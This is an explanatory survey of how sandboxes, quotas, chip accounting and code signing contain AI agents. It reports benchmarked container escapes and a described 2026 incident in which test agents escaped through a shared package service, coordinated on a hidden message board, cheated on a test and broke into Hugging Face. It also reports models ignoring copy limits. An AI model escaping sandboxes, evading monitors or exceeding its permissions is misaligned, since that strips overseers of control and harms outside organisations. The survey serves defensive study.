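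### Containers and small virtual machines

Most sandboxes for AI agents are containers. A container is a group of ordinary processes that can access only the files, processes and network connections assigned to it. All containers on a machine share the same kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape from any of them. System-call filters such as Linux's seccomp reduce this risk by blocking kernel requests that the program doesn't need to make.

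A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the program its own kernel. The microVM runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. A program that takes over its own kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the real machine. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), the largest companies that run AI models typically use microVMs or something similar. Much open-source agent software uses plain containers, which are faster and compatible with more programs.

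Marchand and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well containers confine AI agents. In each of its 18 tasks, an agent works inside a container to which the researchers have deliberately added one known weakness. Some weaknesses are careless settings common in real systems, and others are old flaws in the container software or the kernel. The agent is told to escape, but not which weakness is present. It succeeds if it can read a particular file outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes it is still sandboxed.

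In the first round, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their runs. They did well on the careless settings, succeeded in 40% of runs at the middle level of difficulty, and failed every time at the two hardest levels. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B escaped in 16% of its runs overall. Many attempts cost around a dollar each, so an attacker could afford a lot of them.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which summarises those early results, estimates that the hardest tasks would take an experienced security professional one to two hours. The results were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million in the first round, so the extra computation may explain part of the improvement. All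 14 of its failed attempts ended with the sandbox crashing or freezing while the model was trying to break out. An operator might well notice a crash, but a crash is little evidence that the sandbox is secure.

The test shows that a leading model will probably find a known weakness if there is one. Avoiding every such weakness is difficult even for specialists. While the researchers were building the test, models found four unintended ways out, two of which used default login details left on the surrounding virtual machine. The test's figures do not give the chance of escape from a well-maintained container, because every task contained an exploitable weakness, nobody was watching for attacks, and escapes through the hypervisor were outside the test.

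Marchand and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on a plain container alone. They cite guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a tightly configured container inside it. This advice is sensible, but it concerns the boundary between a program and its host, and the most serious escape so far went through a service outside that boundary.

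### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit software flaws. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have. Each AI agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct connection to the internet. Between July 11 and 13, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a very large public collection of AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves from start to finish.

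OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the escape to a shared package service. AI agents often need to install software packages, but letting them download packages directly from the internet would have defeated the purpose of the sandbox. OpenAI instead ran an internal service, built on a product called Artifactory, that fetched packages from the internet and passed them to the agents. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws to turn this service into a general route to the internet.

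On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got out instead through the package service, the one exception OpenAI had left to the block on direct connections.

Lampson's transitivity rule covers this case almost exactly. The confined agents called another program, the package service, so OpenAI needed to be able to trust that service or confine it too. The service had unknown flaws and an internet connection, so it was neither trustworthy nor confined.

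The service also gave the agents a way to communicate. They shared one login and could read and write files in the service's storage. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and left their own. By July they had a message board with conventions for addressing one another, sharing tools and settling conflicts. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

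In Lampson's terms, the board was a storage channel, the kind he and Lipner thought easiest to close. The board made separate sandboxes much less useful, because agents could build on each other's discoveries. On July 10, for example, one agent found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the others.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test and had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

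OpenAI had several warnings before this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call linked it to the cybersecurity test but advised that the test need not stop. The package service broke down under the agents' activity on July 4. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator rights on it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet the following day.

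| Date (July 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service and start a new message board |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems |
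| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and begins containment |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident |

The alert came on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended, and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI rather than the intrusion. Investigators connected the two when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Covino and colleagues, who wrote before the technical report appeared, put the discovery on July 18 or 19. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own.

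A six-day gap would have mattered a great deal if the agents had been trying to steal model weights, because 140 gigabytes can leave a network in that time at a steady 2.2 megabits per second, which is slower than most home connections.

On July 20, OpenAI took its first measures. It blocked the test, cut the research containers' outside connections, removed the package service from them and required every research container to run in a microVM. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

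The permanent changes follow the transitivity rule more closely. High-risk work is no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except for a controlled cache of web content when a task needs it. Each sandbox has two independent layers of network controls, one of them outside the sandbox. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services that agents can still reach, and adding tripwires to detect intruders.

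OpenAI is extending its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to cover training and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign. It estimates that the new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible but was made with hindsight, and faster alerts alone would not have been enough, because staff received an alarm on June 27 and let the test continue. A new rule requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and this may matter more than the monitor.

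Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, who investigated the incident with colleagues there and at Redwood Research, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because models will be much more capable in six months. She argues for training models so that they are not inclined to cheat. Such training would help, but no developer can yet verify that it has worked, and a sandbox is most valuable when the training has failed.

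### Tests with an open network

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

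No model had to break out of its sandbox in these cases, because the sandboxes were not properly isolated. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, since the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Telling a model that nothing around it is real may make a test more informative, but it also removes a reason for restraint if the sandbox turns out to be open.

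AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gives models internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. On July 28, 2026, it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents had acted against real people or organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs of one test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Testers who need internet access for realistic results have to give up network isolation, the sandbox's strongest protection, and depend on monitoring instead.

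### Whose machine it is

Sandboxes can still make it much harder for a model to steal its own weights. An AI agent's sandbox normally holds its tools and working files, while the weights sit on other servers that compute the model's answers. The agent would have to leave the sandbox, reach those servers, copy a very large file and send it out. Each step gives the developer another chance to block or notice the attempt, unless a shared service offers a way around all of them. The agent's sandbox does much less against an employee or a spy who already has access to the weights.

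Once a model's weights are on a thief's computer, the thief decides what the model may read and contact. An AI system that copies itself to a rented machine has similar control over its own access. The cloud company's hypervisor keeps customers apart, but it lets each customer run a model and use the internet because customers pay for those services.

Owners of ordinary machines can partly protect themselves. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the AI agent would have gained much less by breaking into a web application that was tightly sandboxed and held no login details for the whole machine. But these measures protect only machines whose owners set them up before the agent arrives.

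## Resource accounting and limits on copying

A program can obey every access rule on a machine and make the machine useless by running without pause, filling the memory or starting more and more copies of itself. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen agent that started far too many copies of its service had permission to start them. Jansen and Karygiannis describe a related problem in which one mobile agent draws another into an endless conversation. Each message looks legitimate, but the second agent never gets back to its work.

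Access rules apply to each request separately. Resource accounting instead tracks the total processor time, memory, network traffic or money a program has used, and stops the program when the total reaches a limit. For programs that copy themselves, the difficult part is deciding which total a new copy's resource use counts towards.

### Telescript's permits

Telescript's designers built such limits into the language. *Info on Telescript*, a 1994 internet post, calls them crucial for stopping mobile agents from making "a crash-limited number of clones", meaning as many as the computers can hold before they fail.

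Every Telescript process, mobile or stationary, had a permit. General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995) lists these rights and limits:

| Entry | What it controls |
|---|---|
| canGo | Travelling to another place |
| canSend | Making clones and sending each to another place |
| canCreate | Creating another process |
| canRestart | Starting again after termination |
| canCharge | Charging another process for a service |
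| canGrant, canDeny | Raising or lowering certain other processes' permits |
| age | Maximum lifetime, in seconds |
| extent | Maximum size, in bytes |
| charges | Maximum spending, in units called teleclicks |

Two more entries set the process's priority and its authenticity level. Travelling and multiplying were separate rights, so a host could let a mobile agent move on to other machines without letting it clone itself or create other processes.

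A mobile agent was subject to several permits at once: one from its creator, another from the organisation whose computers it was visiting, and a third from the place it had entered. The Telescript interpreter compared the permits and enforced the strictest value for each entry. If the creator allowed 1,000 teleclicks, the organisation 600 and the place 800, the agent could spend 600. When the agent left, the limits of its next stop replaced those of the organisation and place it had visited.

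A mobile agent that tried something its permit forbade got an error and could continue, but one that exceeded its permanent limits on lifetime, size or resource use was terminated, and the interpreter would not restart it. Programmers could guard against this with a stricter temporary permit. The sample shopping program in White's paper limits itself to 90% of its time and computation while it shops, and keeps the other 10% for the return trip.

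The rules for creating new processes mattered most for copying. A new process could not have a more generous permit than its creator's, and its spending allowance had to fit within what the creator had left. The interpreter deducted that allowance from the creator's. Later top-ups worked the same way, so a process and all its descendants shared one budget, however many there were.

Lifetime limits were weaker, because General Magic applied the "what remains" rule only to spending. Under a literal reading of the manual, a program with a one-hour age limit could create a successor in its last minute and give it a full hour. A finite spending limit would eventually end such a chain, but a permit could also leave spending unlimited, and the program could then pass that unlimited spending on to any number of successors.

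Telescript also let an organisation recognise related copies of an agent. Every mobile agent that arrived from outside received a new "brand", and any process it created there inherited the brand. An organisation could have used this to count an agent and its descendants together, although the language included no tool for doing so.

### Counting inside Java

Java's security manager could stop a program from opening a file but not from using all the processor time. Czajkowski, Mayr and colleagues, in *Resource Control for Java Database Extensions*, studied this problem in database servers that let users add their own functions. Writing the functions in Java removed some security risks, but one user's function could still slow down everyone else's. To enforce limits, they used a system called JRes, which kept totals of processor time, memory and network traffic for each thread (a separately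 running part of a program) and called a procedure of the host's choice when a thread went over its limit.

J-SEAL2, a Java system for mobile agents that Binder, Hulaas and Villazón described in 2001, counted the instructions a program executed using ordinary Java code. Before a program ran, J-SEAL2 rewrote it so that each stretch of instructions added its length to a counter. A stretch of 12 instructions inside a loop that ran a thousand times would add 12,000. A separate thread read the counters at intervals and acted on any program that had used too much. As in Telescript, a program that started another could give the new program part of its allowance.

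This worked on any machine that ran Java, but an instruction count is only a rough measure of time. J-SEAL2 also could not count instructions inside library routines written in machine code. Both systems measured use on a single host, so an agent that stayed within the limit at every stop could still travel from host to host indefinitely.

### Bidding for processor time

*Market-based Resource Control for Mobile Agents* (Bredin, Kotz and Rus, 1998) proposed limiting a mobile agent's lifetime resource use by making it pay. In the prototype for D'Agents, a user gives the agent electronic cash to buy everything it needs, including processor time, disk space and database searches. The agent stops when the cash runs out. The researchers hoped hosts would have "enough charity" to send it home, or at least to send notice that it had terminated.

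The cash consists of electronic bills, each with a serial number and the issuing bank's cryptographic signature. The signature does not stop a program from copying a bill and spending it twice, so a seller sends each bill to its own bank, which passes it to the issuing bank. The issuing bank checks the signature and records the bill as used, and the seller gets a new bill for the same amount. For large deals, buyer and seller can each leave a deposit with an arbiter, who keeps one side's deposit if the other complains of being cheated.

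Hosts can set fixed prices or hold auctions. Bredin and colleagues chose the sealed-bid second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If three mobile agents bid 9, 7 and 4 units for some processor time, the first gets it and pays 7. Each agent does best by bidding what the time is worth to it, so one round of bidding is enough.

Low bidders can wait a very long time. The paper derives an approximate lower bound on a bidder's average wait, (1 − ρ)/(ln ρ)², where ρ is the share of time the machine spends on higher bidders. In the model's units, the bound is about 1 when higher bidders take half the machine's time, 9 when they take 90%, and 99 when they take 99%. In a simulation with eight bidders, the poorest gave up after a few transactions.

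Bredin and colleagues regarded this as a flaw because the auction favoured rich agents too much, but it has some value as a limit on copying. A program that divides its cash among many copies makes each one a low bidder. The copies would hardly run on a busy machine, but they would run almost for free on an idle machine with no minimum price.

Payment also gives machine owners a reason to run strangers' programs. Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1999) state this aim explicitly in *Mobile-Agent Planning in a Market-Oriented Environment*. But payment also lets anyone who owns a machine earn cash to send out more mobile agents. The researchers expected people to trade this cash for dollars, so a mobile agent's budget would be as large as its owner could afford.

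### Allowances that need renewing

A user who no longer needs a mobile agent may not know where it is. Researchers called such an agent an orphan, and wanted hosts to recognise and remove it without searching the whole network.

*A Protocol for Orphan Detection and Termination in Mobile Agent Systems* (Baumann, 1997) considered giving each mobile agent a supply of "energy". The host deducts energy at regular intervals and for each service the agent uses. When the supply runs low, the agent can request more from its home application and then sleep, which uses very little. If the application denies the request or no longer exists, the energy runs out and the host terminates the agent.

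Baumann saw that programs could use copying to get around an energy limit. A malicious program could create a dormant child with a full supply of energy. The child could start running when its parent terminated and then do the same, so the chain could continue indefinitely. The remedy was to take the child's energy from its parent's supply and to cap the amount that one program could hold.

A dishonest host can take a visiting agent's energy but cannot spend it as it could money, so it has less reason to steal. However, an application that runs only every other week has to give its mobile agents a large energy reserve, which lets unwanted programs survive longer.

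*The Shadow Approach* (Baumann and Rothermel, 1998) replaces the energy supply with a regular check. The application leaves a small record, called a shadow, on a machine that is always online. Each mobile agent has a fixed time to live. When that time runs out, the host checks whether the shadow still exists. If it does, the agent can get more time. Otherwise, the host removes the agent. A new copy depends on the same shadow as the agent that created it and gets only that agent's remaining time.

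Deleting the shadow therefore eventually terminates the whole family, wherever its members are. They can survive for at most the time to live plus the time hosts wait for an answer. With a one-hour time to live and a five-minute wait, all would be gone within 65 minutes. However, a network failure can also kill programs somebody still needs, because hosts treat an unreachable shadow as a deleted one.

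The shadow limits how long copies last after somebody decides to end them, but it does not limit their number. A program that doubled every ten minutes would have 64 copies after an hour, and all of them would keep running as long as the shadow kept renewing them. Similarly, closing a developer account would end AI systems that spread only their harness, but somebody has to notice them first.

### Splitting a thousand units

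Suppose a program starts with 1,000 units and divides its budget equally each time it copies itself. After one doubling, there are two copies with 500 units each. After ten doublings, there are 1,024 copies with about 0.98 units each, and the total is still 1,000.

Growth stops sooner if copying uses up resources. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 units, each act of copying uses one unit, and the two resulting programs split the rest equally. After k doublings, each program has 1,001/2ᵏ − 1 units. After nine doublings, there are 512 programs with about 0.96 units each, less than the one unit needed to copy again. Together they have used 511 units on copying and have 489 left for work.

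The limit holds only if nobody can forge units. If the program's balance is a number in its own data, copying the program also copies the balance, and ten doublings turn 1,000 units into more than a million. The balance therefore has to be stored where the program cannot change it, such as in the host's records or in a bank like the one in Bredin and colleagues' system.

Every host also has to enforce the budget. A host that deducts nothing for the resources a program uses can run as many copies as its hardware will hold, although those copies still need valid units to run on hosts that do enforce the budget. A host that deducts units but misreports what a program used is part of the malicious host problem.

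Even with both conditions in place, the budget no longer limits copying once copies can earn more than they cost to run. If a suitable chip rents for $1.50 an hour, a copy costs $36 a day. Suppose a new copy needs a week's rent in advance, or $252. A copy that earns $30 a day eventually runs out of money. One that earns $40 can pay for another copy every 63 days, and one that earns $72 can do so every seven days. In the last two cases, the starting budget affects only how soon growth begins.

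In a closed scheme, theft moves units from other people's programs to the thief's without changing the total. If units can be bought with ordinary money, a thief can also raise the total by buying units with money stolen outside the scheme.

### Quotas and spending caps on AI agents

Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token and can limit each account's usage. Cloud companies limit how many chips an account can rent, and container software can cap a sandbox's memory and processor time. Testers such as Marchand and colleagues use these tools, so *Back to the Future*, on the blog spellboundproductions, exaggerates the lack of quotas when it contrasts Telescript's permits with a "Wild West" of AI agents with unchecked permissions.

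A quota has to cover all copies together. If an operator caps each copy at $50 a day, an agent that starts seven copies has $350 a day to spend. If the cap covers the whole job, the seven copies share $50, as a Telescript family would have done. Some cloud budgets only send the customer a warning, while the machines keep running and adding to the bill.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for an enforced limit. Qwen3-32B usually kept copying after Zhang and colleagues had forbidden it. If the cluster's software had blocked new copies from starting, the limit would have held whether or not the model followed instructions.

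Shared services need quotas as well. A limit on each agent's requests and storage might have kept OpenAI's package service from breaking down and made the message board harder to use. It would not have fixed the flaws that let the agents reach the internet. Quotas are much better at limiting large-scale copying than at preventing one harmful act, because an agent needs very little computing power to read a password or send a short command.

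### Accounting for a laboratory's chips

An AI system that copied itself inside its developer's data centre would already have the weights and suitable hardware nearby. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote in 2024 about "rogue deployments", in which a model runs without the developer's usual safety measures. One way to look for them is to match every chip's activity to a job that a named person has approved.

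Usage totals for the whole data centre are too coarse to reveal a copy that runs on one chip. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 240,000 chip-hours a day, and the copy uses 24 of them, or 0.01%. Crashed jobs and idle time could easily hide a difference that small. The developer would have to compare records chip by chip, and get the measurements from equipment that the AI system could not alter.

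Such records could reveal a chip that is busy without an approved job, but they would show much less about what happens inside approved jobs. During the Hugging Face incident, complete records of chip use would have shown OpenAI's own test and the people responsible for it, but nothing obviously wrong. Accounting is better suited to the narrower task of finding large unauthorised copies. For that purpose it seems well worth doing, because a developer owns the chips and can measure their use without a new law.

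### Identity checks on cloud customers

Outside the laboratory, a quota on an account achieves little if an AI system can open another account, because each new account would come with its own quota. Baumann closed this loophole by taking a child agent's energy from its parent. Cloud companies can close it only if they know which accounts belong to the same customer.

In January 2021, the US president ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. It would require companies to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, hold their foreign resellers to similar standards, and report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal in 2025. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop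 and use AI systems, and has no general requirement to check the identities of people who rent computers. China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires users to give their real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration.

Most proposals for checks on customers who rent computing power address dangers other than self-copying AI. Egan and Heim, for example, argued in 2023 for checking customers who rent enough to train the most advanced models. That threshold would miss a copy that rents one chip. Checking every customer would cover it, but would cost more and intrude further on privacy.

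RepliBench found that identity checks stopped the models it tested, which is mildly encouraging. Today's models are far more capable and may get past them. A person who wants an AI system to spread could also pass the check on its behalf, but the provider would then have someone to hold responsible.

### How a replicating AI would pay for computers

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, the evaluation group METR examined how self-copying AI systems could earn money. Its main example was business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to divert a payment. METR estimated that AI systems with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, although it was not prioritizing this scenario in its own work.

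At $1.50 an hour per chip, $200 million would rent about 15,000 chips for a year. That would be enough to run many copies of a small model, but the 5% share assumed that the AI systems would succeed rather than predicting it. To reach that share, they would have to compete with human criminals, avoid having their accounts frozen, and find providers willing to keep accepting their money.

Later experiments have mostly not required AI systems to pay for the machines they run on. The worm built by Guan and colleagues ran on captured machines, and the Palisade researchers rented all the machines in their chain themselves. Neither experiment tested whether an AI system can earn enough to cover its own costs, so METR's estimate of income remains largely untested, while the evidence that systems can copy themselves without income has become stronger.

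Budgets can therefore limit copying on machines whose owners meter their use and cut off customers who do not pay. They may also help when an AI system captures a rented machine, if the victim has set a firm spending cap. They do little on machines that people own outright. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 television boxes for about $825 in total. After that, a model could run on them for the price of the electricity, which the owner would pay if the machine were captured.

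## Code signing and state appraisal

The owner of a machine can also refuse to run a program unless somebody trustworthy vouches for it. In mobile agent systems, the program's author or sender vouched for it by attaching a digital signature before it left. AI developers have begun to sign model weights in the same way.

### From hash to signature

The signer first runs the file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a 4-kilobyte mobile agent or 140 gigabytes of weights. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. MD5, an older function, once seemed to have this property too, but by 2001 Hefeeda and Bhargava considered its security questionable.

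Next, the signer combines the hash with a private key, a secret number only the signer has, to produce the signature. To verify it, the recipient hashes the file again and uses the signer's public key, which anyone may have, to check that the signature matches the new hash. If somebody altered the file on the way, the check fails.

The recipient also has to know who owns the public key. A company called a certificate authority checks the signer's identity and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular person or firm.

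A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular private key signed this exact file. It does not prove that the file is safe, because a careless programmer can sign a faulty program and a criminal can sign malware. Hefeeda and Bhargava call code signing "digital shrink-wrap", after the plastic film that showed a software box had not been opened since it left the factory.

### ActiveX and signed applets

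Microsoft's ActiveX let web pages deliver programs to a Windows PC. The user chose whether to give a signed program full access to the machine or not run it at all. Loureiro and colleagues object that a user without administrator rights could put the whole machine at risk by approving a program. They also doubt that people can tell from a program's signature whether to run it.

Java 1.1 also let signed applets use every feature of Java, but it ran unsigned applets in the sandbox. A Java user could therefore try a stranger's program without trusting the stranger, while an ActiveX user had to trust the program completely or not run it.

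In Java 1.2, a program's signature established who had vouched for it, and the host's access rules separately determined what programs from that signer could do. Separating these decisions is the better design, even though most developers found Java's permissions too complicated.

### Stolen keys and false names

Even good access rules fail if an unauthorized person can sign code. The *Subvert Trust Controls* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists several groups that signed malware with stolen certificates. One group, CopyKittens, used a certificate from AI Squared, a legitimate company.

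A developer may have to replace a signing certificate even if nobody has misused it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how, on March 31, an automated process for signing OpenAI's Mac apps ran a malicious version of the software library Axios. The process had access to the certificate that identifies an app as OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably had not obtained the certificate, but decided to revoke it anyway. All users of the Mac apps had to update them. OpenAI delayed full revocation until May 8 because revoking the certificate immediately might have blocked legitimate apps the first time users opened them.

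Attackers also target certificate authorities. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that an intruder obtained code-signing certificates from the authority DigiCert in April 2026 and that a few were used to sign malware. DigiCert revoked the certificates within 24 hours of discovering the problem and backdated the revocation to their date of issue. Without the backdating, malware signed before the revocation might still have passed as genuine.

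Criminals can also obtain certificates under false names instead of stealing keys. In May 2026 Microsoft disrupted a group it calls Fox Tempest, which sold signatures to ransomware gangs for thousands of dollars. The group had very likely used stolen identities to pass the identity checks. Its certificates lasted only 72 hours, which limits the harm from any one of them, but the group created more than a thousand. Microsoft has revoked over a thousand certificates that it attributes to the group. The signatures the group sold were mathematically valid, so a computer that checked nothing else would have accepted them.

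### Intact code with altered data

The author can sign a mobile agent's code, but a signature made at the start cannot cover data that is supposed to change at every stop. A correctly signed agent can therefore arrive in a harmful state, even if every key is safe.

Farmer and colleagues give the example of a mobile agent that helps defend a network. It visits an untrusted machine, lists the programs running there, and takes the list back to a trusted computer. If the untrusted machine tampers with the agent's stored addresses, the agent can instead list the programs on the trusted computer and deliver that list to the attacker, even though its code is still exactly what its author signed.

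The sender can sign any data that never changes. In the flight example, the customer always wants two seats, so a signature over that number would expose United's attempt to change it to 100. The sender can't sign the fares in advance because the agent collects them on the way. Farmer and colleagues recommend that an agent make critical decisions, such as which flight to book, on a neutral machine that belongs to the customer or a travel agency.

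### Appraising an agent's state

A second paper by Farmer and colleagues, *Authentication and State Appraisal* (1996), proposed state appraisal for data that has to change. An appraisal function is a small program that takes a mobile agent's current state and computes the maximum permissions the agent may have in that state. The agent's author supplies one function and the sender supplies another. Both functions travel with the code under a signature, so a host on the route cannot change them unnoticed.

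When the agent arrives, the host verifies the signatures and runs the two functions. It then applies its own policy to the result. If A(s) and S(s) are the permissions that the author's and sender's functions allow in state s, and H is the set the host is willing to grant, the agent gets

P = A(s) ∩ S(s) ∩ H,

meaning only the permissions in all three sets. A Telescript permit set its limits in advance, whereas these permissions depend on the data the agent is carrying. The author can use this to prevent a corrupted agent from doing damage in the author's name, and the sender can use it to limit costs.

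Suppose a customer sends out a mobile agent with $500 to buy spare parts. The agent records the price of each purchase and the money it has left. The sender's appraisal function adds these amounts. If the total is $500, the agent may spend what remains. If not, it loses permission to buy and may only return home. The agent has bought parts for $120 and $80, so it should have $300 left when it reaches the next host.

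| What the previous host did | Recorded purchases | Recorded money left | Total | Permission to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $120, $80 | $300 | $500 | Up to $300 |
| Raised the spending limit | $120, $80 | $3,000 | $3,200 | None |
| Deleted a purchase and raised the limit to match | $120 | $380 | $500 | Up to $380 |
| Raised a competitor's quoted price from $90 to $140 | $120, $80 | $300 | $500 | Up to $300 |

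The function catches the crude change in the second row. It misses the change in the third, where the false figures still add up, so the agent can overspend by $80. The sender could require a signed receipt for every purchase, but that would expose invented purchases, not deleted ones. In the last row the spending limit is correct but the agent buys from the wrong shop, and no calculation on its data can show that the $140 figure was originally $90.

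State appraisal therefore works only against changes that somebody foresaw and could express as a rule. A complicated agent has a vast number of possible states, and subtle attacks are much harder to anticipate than a spending limit set ten times too high. Farmer and colleagues conceded that it may not always be possible to tell normal results from deceptive ones.

### Path histories

A host may also want to know who could have altered an agent's data. Jansen and Karygiannis describe path histories, which are signed records of the machines a mobile agent has visited. Each host adds an entry naming itself and the next host. The signature on each entry also covers the previous one, so a later host cannot change an earlier entry without being detected. The receiving host checks the record and decides how far to trust the agent.

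The record grows with each stop. If hosts check one entry at the first stop, two at the second and so on, a ten-stop trip takes 55 signature checks and a twenty-stop trip takes 210. A more basic weakness is that a path history doesn't show what happened at each host. The flight agent has to visit both airlines, so American has no reason to reject the agent just because it has visited United. The record is more useful after a fraud, because a host cannot deny an entry it signed.

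### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University found a way for a host to accept code without trusting its author at all. Under their scheme, proof-carrying code, the host publishes a safety policy written in formal logic, and the author has to prove that the program obeys it. Hefeeda and Bhargava describe the exchange in five steps:

1. The author adds notes to the program that explain its safety-relevant properties, and sends it to the host.
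2. A tool on the host inspects the program. It checks simple matters itself, such as whether jumps stay inside the program's code. For each instruction that might break the policy, it writes down the condition under which that instruction is safe.
3. The author, or anyone else, proves that these conditions always hold and sends the proof.
4. A checker on the host confirms that every step of the proof follows from the agreed rules, and that the proof concerns these conditions and no others.
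5. The host runs the program without further safety checks.

Suppose the policy lets a program write only to a table with ten slots, numbered 0 to 9, and the program has a loop that writes to slot i. The host's tool produces the condition that i is always between 0 and 9 when the program writes. The programmer proves this by showing that i starts at 0 and rises by one each time, and that the loop stops before writing once i reaches 10. If somebody on the network changes the loop to run to 20, the host derives a new condition from the altered program. The old proof does not prove the new condition, so the host rejects the program without needing a signature.

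With proof-carrying code, a proof can be hard to find, but the host can check it quickly and needs to do so only once. Software fault isolation, by contrast, slows a program down for as long as it runs. When Loureiro and colleagues reviewed proof-carrying code, people still had to write most proofs by hand. A proof also guarantees only what the policy states. For example, a proof that a program stays in its own memory does not show that it will buy the cheapest flight.

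### Signing a model

Model weights are easier to sign than mobile agents in one respect, because they do not normally change while the model runs. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A common format for the signatures followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists the hash of every file in a model's package and signs the whole list. If someone changes a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and updating the list to match invalidates the signature.

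NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's model hub, Kaggle, automatically signed each upload in the uploader's name.

The Kaggle version used Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate after the signer logs in, so nobody has to guard a private key for years. This moves the risk to the login. In *No, not RSA-2048*, Chainguard describes a flaw it discovered that let an attacker with one stolen login token gain permanent signing access.

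Few users seem to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of machines. KServe normally downloads the weights after the cluster has finished its security checks, so a model that somebody swapped in storage would still start. Red Hat ships a tool that verifies a model's signature before the model starts, but only for jobs the operator has marked for checking. Otherwise verification remains manual.

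Checking a finished model that arrives over a network could add almost no time, which weakens the case for skipping it. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate pass afterwards. However, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that ordinary processors are too slow to sign and verify the largest models, which exceed a terabyte, at every stage of production. Each change to a model also requires a new hash and signature.

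### The versions people actually run

People mostly run compressed versions of published models on home computers. Compression stores each weight in about four bits instead of 16, which shrinks a 140-gigabyte model to roughly 40 gigabytes. It also changes every file's hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. A third party usually does the compressing and can sign the result, but that signature would not show that the compressed model came from the original weights without tampering.

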